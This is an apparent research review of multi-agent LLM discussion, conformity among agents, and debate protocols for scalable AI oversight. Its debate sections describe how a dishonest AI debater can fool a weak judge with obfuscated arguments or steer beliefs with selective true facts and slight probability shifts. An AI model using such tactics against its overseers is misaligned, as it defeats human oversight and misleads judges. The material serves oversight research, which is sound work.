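Choi and colleagues tried a larger Qwen model on two tests, and it did almost equally well with discussion and with voting. When they gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds, compared with 82.4% for voting.

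### The argument that discussion adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that discussion doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. It has three premises:

- Each agent has a degree of belief in every possible answer and picks its reply at random in those proportions. With a 60% belief in the right answer, it gives that answer 60% of the time.
- An agent treats each reply it reads as one more observation and adds it to a running count. A careful argument counts for no more than a guess.
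- The agents whose replies it reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it does. This is true of identical agents that all read one another.

The expected share of right replies therefore equals the agent's current belief, so adding those replies to the count leaves the expected belief unchanged. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

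For example, suppose five agents each start with the equivalent of three observations for the right answer and two for a wrong one, which gives a 60% belief in the right answer. Each agent then reads all five replies, including its own, and counts each as one more observation. If four replies are right, every agent's belief rises to 70%. If two are right, it falls to 50%. On average three are right, so the average belief stays at 60%.

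Discussion can still make the final vote less accurate. In this example, a vote before discussion is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round is right 66.7% of the time. All five agents have read the same replies, so an unlucky first round misleads them all and makes their errors more correlated.

In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, as the proof predicts. But this doesn't confirm the second premise, because agents might respond to arguments and still gain nothing on average if good and bad arguments changed the same number of answers.

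Another test suggests that agents abandon right answers during discussion. Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 83%, well above a simple vote. The rule cannot be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer, and part of the gain comes from preserving lucky guesses. Two usable substitutes, which pulled agents toward the previous round's majority, reached about 75% and 76%, slightly below the vote.

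### When discussion could beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove a theorem with the opposite conclusion to that of Choi and colleagues. The two mathematical models differ mainly in what an agent learns from a reply. Choi and colleagues treat a reply as one more vote for an answer, while Hu and colleagues treat it as evidence about the right way to understand the question, with some replies being much stronger evidence than others.

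Suppose a question has two interpretations that three agents initially consider equally likely. Two replies favor the wrong interpretation, and each is twice as likely to come from someone who holds it. The third reply contains reasoning that is ten times as likely to come from someone who holds the right one. The odds are then 10 to 4 (2 × 2) in favor of the right interpretation, so each agent should be about 71% confident in it. A vote would choose the wrong answer by two to one, and agents that only counted replies would move toward it.

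According to the theorem, discussion is more likely than an initial majority vote to end in the right answer if several conditions hold. The most important is a "correct seed", meaning at least one early reply that fits the right interpretation better than it fits any other. The right interpretation must also fit the question best and lead to right answers more often than the other interpretations. No agent may rule it out in advance, and the replies must be independent of one another once the interpretation is fixed.

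A correct seed doesn't guarantee success on a particular question. If the third reply in the example were only twice as likely under the right interpretation, the odds would be 2 to 4, and the agents would lean toward the wrong one. The right argument has to outweigh all the wrong ones together. It is also doubtful that replies are independent after the first round, because agents have read one another's replies and may repeat them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying and shared biases can violate the independence condition.

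The experiments used seven agents and up to ten rounds. Discussion beat a majority vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, did worse in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only proprietary model, improved on all six tests, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. But most gains were within the margin of error, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a reasoning test. On one test, the seven agents were usually either all correct or all wrong by the second round.

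Neither theorem settles whether discussion works, because real agents may weigh arguments on one task and count heads on another.

### Switching from right to wrong

Wynn and colleagues studied discussion among models of unequal ability. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and compared each group's vote before and after two rounds of discussion.

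| Test | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0 | 10 | none | 8.0 points |
| Broad knowledge | 3 | 7 | 5.6 points | 12.0 points |
| Grade-school math | 6 | 4 | 4.4 points | 6.8 points |

Many of the changes are small compared with the margin of error, but the losses on common-sense questions are consistent. Agents often switched from right to wrong answers after reading each other's reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed reasoning instead of challenging it. Even a group with a majority of strong agents, two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one of Mistral, lost about two points on both common-sense and broad-knowledge questions.

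The agents might have found the wrong arguments convincing, or they might simply have followed the group. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, isolated the second effect by removing arguments altogether. They gave each agent one of two arbitrary options, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

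P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

where m is the share of agents with the first option minus the share with the second, and β is what the researchers call the *majority force*. With β at 1, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 60% of the time, so the split persists. With β at 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

The majority force was generally stronger in more capable models and weaker in larger groups. The largest group that could reliably reach full agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Neither option in this experiment was better, so following the majority was not a mistake. The study attracted press coverage when *Science Advances* published it in 2026. In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*,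 De Marzo cautions that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

Other experiments asked agents a question with an obvious answer, after telling them that everyone else had given an answer that was in fact wrong. The psychologist Solomon Asch did this with people in the 1950s, using lines of different lengths. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a version by De Marzo's team. Models that were always right on their own began to choose the wrong line, more often when the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked a model the same question many times before and after showing it a false consensus, and also found that frontier models conform.

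*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no conformity when the prompt didn't identify the experiment. Naming the experiment made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B follow the wrong majority but had no effect on two Llama models. Some apparent conformity may therefore come from models imitating a famous experiment described in their training data. Conformity in a panel seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompt, so a developer would have to test each system for it.

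Conformity can also keep a group away from the position it would otherwise reach. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested groups of 50 agents on pairs of political and social opinions. Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B always came to favor renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. But on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, the paper's fitted model predicted that a large enough initial majority could hold the group in the position it would normally reject. Planted agents that never change position can push a group into such a state, and the group can stay there after they leave. The paper calls these states "misaligned", but it defines them by the group's usual leaning, which isn't necessarily what people would want.

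### Recent models and opinion questions

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 questions about political and social issues. Agents in groups of two or three each gave an independent opinion, then replied to one another under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions.

The agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But an agent's final choice matched its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons, and much of the visible disagreement was therefore a difference in tone.

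This stability seems to conflict with the conformity experiments, but the conditions were very different. Qian's agents had already given an answer with reasons, and they faced only one or two other agents. De Marzo's agents saw a long list of choices and had no reason to prefer either option. Agents may follow a majority mainly when they have little other basis for choosing.

The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the agents were right to keep their positions. It does suggest that discussion among models probably won't resolve a dispute over values, so a developer will still need a rule for choosing an answer.

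### Limiting when agents talk and what they read

Several methods published in 2026 try to keep the benefits of discussion without the losses. Yoa, Sim and colleagues argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) that the two theorems are compatible, because discussion is neutral when similar agents exchange similar answers and useful when one agent can correct another. Their system therefore starts with a single agent, the "leader", answering alone. If the leader assigned high probabilities to the words of its answer, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise a second agent challenges it and the leader revises. Further agents join only if the leader is still uncertain.

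The table gives results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 math problems. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Discussion among three agents, then a vote | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Discussion only when uncertain | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Five runs of that system, then a vote | 88.0% | 5,400 |

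The 0.8-point lead over the vote amounts to four problems, so the lower cost is the more convincing result. The method depends on uncertainty predicting errors well. Across two models, the most confident answers were right 85.5% of the time and the least confident 50.9%. About one in seven of the most confident answers was therefore wrong, and the system would accept those without discussion.

Another option is to filter what agents read. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a model select the replies that disagreed most with one another and with the majority, and the other agents then received those replies word for word. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the two in the majority read only the argument for B. Agents also saw the previous vote and a measure of each reply's uncertainty.

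Across four small models, this method beat a simple vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average, and ordinary discussion by 2.1 to 9.7. It makes a minority's argument more prominent whether or not the argument is right, so its success depends on agents recognizing good arguments. It also uses more computation than a single vote, and that computation could instead be used to add voters. Qian cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues in which discussion did better at some computing budgets and repeated sampling from one model did better at others.

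*Minority Sentinel* (2026) looks for good reasons to overturn a majority. It instructs agents to change an answer only if they find a concrete logical reason. GPT-4o then examines the arguments, without access to the correct answer, and records whether the minority has new evidence or has found an error, and how many agents seem to be following others blindly.

### Arguments that other agents can check

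*Reasoning Jury*, a system from Amazon, requires this kind of specific evidence from the start. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, use it to find mistakes in long solutions to problems such as those in math olympiads. The solution is divided into numbered steps, and the system works in two phases:

1. Several models, the jurors, read the solution independently. For each mistake, a juror names the step, explains what went wrong, rates the severity and quotes the passage.
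2. In *consolidation*, one model reads the solution again with all the jurors' findings and produces a final list. In *deliberation*, the jurors argue over the findings, while a moderator who hasn't seen the problem or the solution decides who speaks next and when to stop.

Independent jurors can help here even if they are all copies of one model. Suppose each of three jurors finds 60% of the mistakes, and their misses are independent. Together they find 94%, but a majority vote on each step would catch only 65%. False alarms add up too. If each juror wrongly flags 10% of the sound steps, together they flag 27%. The second phase therefore has to remove false alarms without discarding real mistakes that only one juror found.

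Wang and colleagues scored systems on the mistakes they found and the sound steps they left alone. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored up to 12 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro individually. The jury cost 16% as much as Opus when it used deliberation and 8% as much when it used consolidation. Its advantage doesn't extend to every frontier model. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone, ten points above Opus.

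A further test suggests that the explanations are useful in themselves. Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 solutions in which the jury had found problems. It succeeded 71.2% of the time when told only which steps were wrong, and 76.2% when also told what the errors were and how serious they were.

Discussion can fail even when an answer can be verified. Qwen lost 23 points on arithmetic when its agents talked, although sums are easy to check. For discussion to work, the agents also have to check the answer, and a correct check has to count for more than the number of agents who disagree with it. That is more likely if the agents commit to their findings before they talk, cite something specific and can run a test or look up a source.

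*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate erased the disagreement in a panel of models judging whether computer code was correct. If a developer runs the code and counts the result as one extra vote, that vote can break a 4–4 tie before the debate but can't change an 8–0 majority afterwards. The developer should therefore record the models' votes before any discussion and let a reliable test overrule them.

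Discussion may be most valuable when agents have different information. The experiments by Choi, Hu and Wynn did not test this, because every agent received the same question and no private documents. In the medicine example, the agent that has read the label can quote the warning, and the others can look it up. If it reports only that the combination is unsafe, the others have no evidence to check and can only count its answer as a vote.

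## Debate before a judge: what can be proved

Models that discuss a question among themselves have nobody to rule on whose argument is better. *Judged debate* leaves the decision to a judge, usually a person, who may know much less than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to answer, or even to check directly. The simplest version works as follows:

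1. Two models, usually named Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and developers train both models on the results of many debates.

After training, a model can simply answer questions without a debate.

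The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues regard the premise as an empirical matter that may hold for some questions but not others.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether the last reply settles the matter, not compare every destination. A debater who drops an argument and switches to Hawaii loses, so the debate follows a single line of argument. If both debaters are strong, the judge can learn a lot from that line, because each would have attacked a weaker point if there had been one.

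### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

To find out how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, and assumed debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Without any statements, H can settle only the questions it can answer alone. With one statement from Alice, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. With more statements, Alice can win exactly when

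for some x₁, for every y₁, for some x₂, for every y₂, …, H(question, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = "Alice wins"

where the x's are Alice's statements and the y's are Bob's. If longer questions allow proportionately longer debates, H can settle every problem in *PSPACE*. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can reduce a large claim to one the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Alice must also say how many are below 50. If Alice truthfully says 15, the claim implies 11 primes from 50 to 99. Bob knows there are 10, so he points to that half. Alice then has to divide the 11 between two smaller ranges, and Bob again points to the false count. After at most seven rounds, Alice is defending the claim that a single number, such as 91, is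 prime, and the judge only has to check that number. For the first trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

Debaters can check a long calculation in the same way. Alice states the result halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until one step is left. Checking a calculation with 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could carry out, takes 100 rounds.

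Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. Suppose a calculation consists of a million simple operations, each of which combines two bits. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn where Bob is pointing, and three more to check the operation's result against its two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most

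log₂(number of operations) + 3

bits. They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can settle essentially all of PSPACE. They also say that a million-bit question requires only about 20 bits, however complex the problem is. That is slightly too strong, because 20 is roughly the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. If checking the debate itself took a trillion operations, the formula would give 43. Either number is tiny, and the real difficulty lies with the debaters, who again need unlimited computing power.

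### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can tell which half contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an *obfuscated argument*. Neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly find the flaw in such an argument, even if both debaters know there is one.

One example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. A fast test tells Bob that the number is not prime, so one of Alice's two statements must be false. But Bob would have to learn something about the factors to say which one, and a common form of encryption relies on that being infeasible. If Bob guesses which range contains a factor, and Alice keeps dividing the range he picks, the debate will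 almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, so Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, where they found obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. A dishonest debater who does this many times ends up either defending something true or holding many false subclaims, from which almost anything follows.

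Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. An honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. Many justified expert beliefs don't meet this condition, because they rest on experience that experts can't turn into steps a layperson could check. Each of the later protocols relies on one of these two kinds of argument.

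### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Alice must write out her complete argument in steps a person could check. Bob looks for a mistake, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes. Obfuscation doesn't work because Bob can check every step. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. The honest debater has the advantage even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

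Each debater can also cross-examine its opponent by questioning separate copies of it that don't know what the others have said. This makes lying harder because the copies have to give consistent answers.

Human judges don't always agree, so the main version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to combine studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study as clearly flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob objects, the developer asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't object, the debaters jointly generate a random number and use it to exclude the study with 75% probability. This is the same as asking one randomly chosen rater, so the protocol settles each divided judgment by random dictatorship.

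The protocol guarantees the right verdict at least 60% of the time. The developer can raise this figure by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. Each repetition uses new random numbers, so the errors are independent, and 51 repetitions raise the guarantee to about 93%.

The guarantee also requires that small changes in people's judgments have a limited effect on the conclusion. If every judgment shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the conclusion must shift by at most K times that amount. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 separate judgments are all positive. If the chance of each being positive falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of the conclusion falls to 37%, so K must be over 600.

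The number of human judgments depends on K² and not on the length of the argument, so if K stays constant, longer arguments don't require more judgments. But even when K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one objection, because it has to measure the share of people who agree with an error of less than a percentage point. A practical version would have to be much less exact.

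A greater limitation is that someone must be able to write out the full argument. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments very accurately.

### Letting Bob be uncertain

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that examine only a small part of the argument. They released the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in the main theorem in the July 2026 version. Alice, the *prover*, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward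 depends on how far off Bob's estimates are, and she gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the error.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and that there is no chance all ten are true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice obfuscates again, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains very little. In the original game, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim, and he would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

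But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true, and Alice could show only that each was off by 10 points. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. The argument with ten subclaims has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false. An argument that rests on what most studies say has a ρ of only 4 if two thirds of the studies agree.

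If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, she earns a positive reward on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, an honest Bob can keep her reward low without much more computing power than she has, even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated. The protocol therefore tends to reject true claims that have no stable argument. Many mathematical claims are in this group because one wrong step can invalidate their proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those proofs and reserving debate for less exact claims.

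However, the computation Bob needs grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, and with 99 the computation is infeasible. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right result on any particular one.

### Checking robust arguments at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is justified if most of the 99 published papers on a topic are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are and do. If the claim is unjustified, at most 49 papers meet that standard, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know in advance which ones, because he can pick one of the 66 at random and will catch a lie about one time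 in four. With 16 random picks, he will catch at least one lie about 99% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single lie would be enough to change the majority, and a random pick would find it only 2% of the time. Bob would have to check all 50 papers. The protocol instead lets Bob show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he does, Alice loses, even if the claim is true.

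Li and colleagues measure this by *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to the stability measure ρ. To calculate it, we give each subclaim a weight so that any set of subclaims whose errors would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. When Alice cites 66 papers, each can have a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ about 3.9. It is 4 in the idealized case where overturning a two-thirds majority takes errors in exactly a sixth of all the papers. When Alice cites 50 papers, each must have a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

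The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to its weight, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, the judge checks the subclaim they have reached. Alice wins if the answer given for it was right.

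If Alice's claim is false, the false answers are together enough to change the conclusion, so their total weight is at least 1. The total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the judge sees a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The developer therefore has to repeat the debate roughly ρ^d times, while checking every subclaim would take q^d judgments. The table compares these numbers for q = 99.

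| Rounds (d) | Two thirds of papers agree (4^d) | 50 of 99 papers agree (50^d) | Checking everything (99^d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 256 | 6,250,000 | 96,059,601 |

With three rounds and a ρ of 4, a debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 64, so 293 debates have a 99% chance of exposing it. One exposure is enough, because an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would make only one check, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 parts of the argument.

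The resources required still grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn what people think is to ask them one question at a time.

Their protocol also gives the debaters a simpler incentive. Honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a good reply to it. If Alice changes strategy during training, Bob's old reply may stop working. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is dominant. Their guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. But proving that a strategy is best doesn't show that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of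 how people can oversee more capable AI should center on learning.

### True statements with a hidden purpose

A debate can reach the right verdict while one debater influences what else the judge believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a city that asks whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater, Alice, could prove it with evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The city didn't ask about the cause, and her opponent, Bob, has no reason to dispute accurate evidence.

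They prove a formal version of the problem for doubly-efficient debate. Alice shifts every reported probability slightly up or down, depending on the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. With K at 1, Alice can shift each report by up to 1/2,400 with almost no effect on the chance of winning. The information this leaks grows with the number of rounds times the square of the shift, so revealing the hidden answer would take millions of rounds. The bridge example seems more worrying because a few well-chosen facts can suggest a cause in a single debate.

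Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object when Alice's reports lean in one direction over many rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so checking 100 rounds together can reveal shifts about ten times smaller than checking one round can. The judge has to do more work, and the method catches only persistent shifts in the reported numbers. It wouldn't stop Alice from choosing which true facts about the bridge to present.

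### One prover instead of two

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable debaters, at least one of them truthful, so they have the judge question a single prover instead. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that one prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But his proof uses the exact mathematical form of the problem, and human judgment is a *black box*, which we can question but not inspect. Other researchers have proved that no single-prover method works for every calculation that relies on a black box. If one wrong answer could change the result, the judge would have to check every answer, because there is no second debater to point out the wrong one.

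Chen and colleagues found two cases in which a single prover is enough. One is when a small share of wrong answers doesn't change the result. If more than 1% of the answers must be wrong to change it, 459 random checks will find a wrong answer about 99% of the time. The judge must also check that the prover asked the black box the right questions, and much of Chen and colleagues' proof deals with this. They suggest making human judgments more robust by taking the majority answer of several people, but this removes only the errors that people don't share.

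In the other case, the black box is a low-degree polynomial, a kind of formula whose values at different points are closely related. One question to it is then enough, as long as the prover's computing power is limited. A database can be put into this form, but no one knows how to do the same for human judgment.

The first case relies on the same idea as sensitivity-based debate, that a robust argument can be checked at random. Neither method makes the other redundant, because Chen and colleagues' method requires a full description of the calculation at the start, while Alice can construct the argument during a debate. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows how to turn a debate into a single-prover method with the same guarantees if the honest opponent is efficient. Presumably the judge would then have to do Bob's work, which debate is meant to spare the judge.

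### What the judge must get right

All the protocols that rely on human judgment treat people's answers to the final, small questions as correct. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes the usual model as a long procedure that consults people at many points and is impractical to run in full. Debate skips most of the steps. The theorems therefore show that a debate can reach the conclusion people would reach by carrying out the whole procedure, but whether that conclusion is true depends on whether people's answers are right.

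Doubly-efficient debate allows for random variation in people's answers, but not for systematic error. If 75% of raters would call a sound caffeine study flawed, an honest Alice reports 75% and wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate could still work if people were wrong about some of the questions. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists "good human input" among the assumptions a developer would have to defend before relying on debate to show that a system is safe.

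Robust arguments help when mistakes are scattered. A claim supported by 66 of 99 papers would survive if people misjudged as many as 16 of them. But if most of the papers used the same faulty method and people didn't recognize the fault, they could misjudge far more than 16, and Bob couldn't win by pointing out the fault.

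## Debate before a judge: what experiments show

The theorems about debate assume that judges correctly answer the small question left at the end, and they don't show that training will lead debaters to the best strategy. Experiments can test both points, but so far they have used questions much easier than the ones debate is meant for. Some researchers measure whether judges reach more accurate verdicts after reading a debate. Others train models to win debates and check whether the models' answers improve.

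### Judges who can't see the evidence

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In the usual setup, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters can show the judge verified quotes from it. Researchers compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser must argue for one answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. A judge who always believes the adviser is therefore right half the time.

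Debates of only one or two turns between people didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that, with a stronger model as debater, both human and model judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, and that people were better judges than models.

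*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes models trained by debating copies of themselves. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with these debaters than with ones that had only learned to imitate examples. Training single advisers to be more persuasive produced no such gain. But judges did almost as well when two advisers argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judges seem to have benefited from reading evidence for both answers, and hardly at all from the debaters' replies to each other.

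Debate helps less reliably when judges can see everything the debaters see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, in this setting, judges who heard a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own. Much of debate's early success may have come from debaters finding the right passages, which is useful but doesn't show that debate helps judges follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

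### People who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each.

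About half the participants in each group held a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably think 1970s US policy on them concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The table shows how often participants picked the true statement.

| What participants did | Before | After debate or adviser | After discussion |
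|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

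After correction for multiple comparisons, only the second row and the two votes show a statistically significant change. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% means that 38 of 92 people were right at first and 53 were right afterwards. Chance may have contributed, because this group happened to start below 50%, and people who guess again after an unlucky start do better on average. But the people who later discussed a debate with others had also read one first, and their accuracy rose by 11 points. Together, the two groups' results make it likely that reading the debate helped.

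The evidence that debate is better than a single adviser is weaker. The final figures of 57.6% and 48.8% come from about 90 and 80 people, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The adviser was also easy to beat because it defended the false statement half the time, whereas a real chatbot usually gives the answer it considers right.

Carro and colleagues took the votes from their debate experiment, combining the answers of people who had read debates into about 72 groups. Individually, these people were right about 61% of the time, so a simple majority vote improved little on debate alone. Weighting votes by confidence added a few more points, which fits the finding that confident judges were more reliable. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

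Discussion lasted three to ten minutes and brought no significant improvement, perhaps because everyone in a group had just read the same arguments. A developer with several human judges would therefore do better to collect their votes separately, which is also cheaper than arranging a meeting.

Beliefs about obscure technologies are probably easier to change than beliefs people care about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes a similar experiment on COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. According to Carro and colleagues, human judges gained less from debate in that study than in their own, though the judges in that study were also more accurate to begin with.

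### Judges that are models

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so developers would mostly rely on model judges. Carro and colleagues tested several and found no consistent benefit from debate. Without special instructions, the proprietary models already picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, which could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma 3 4B.

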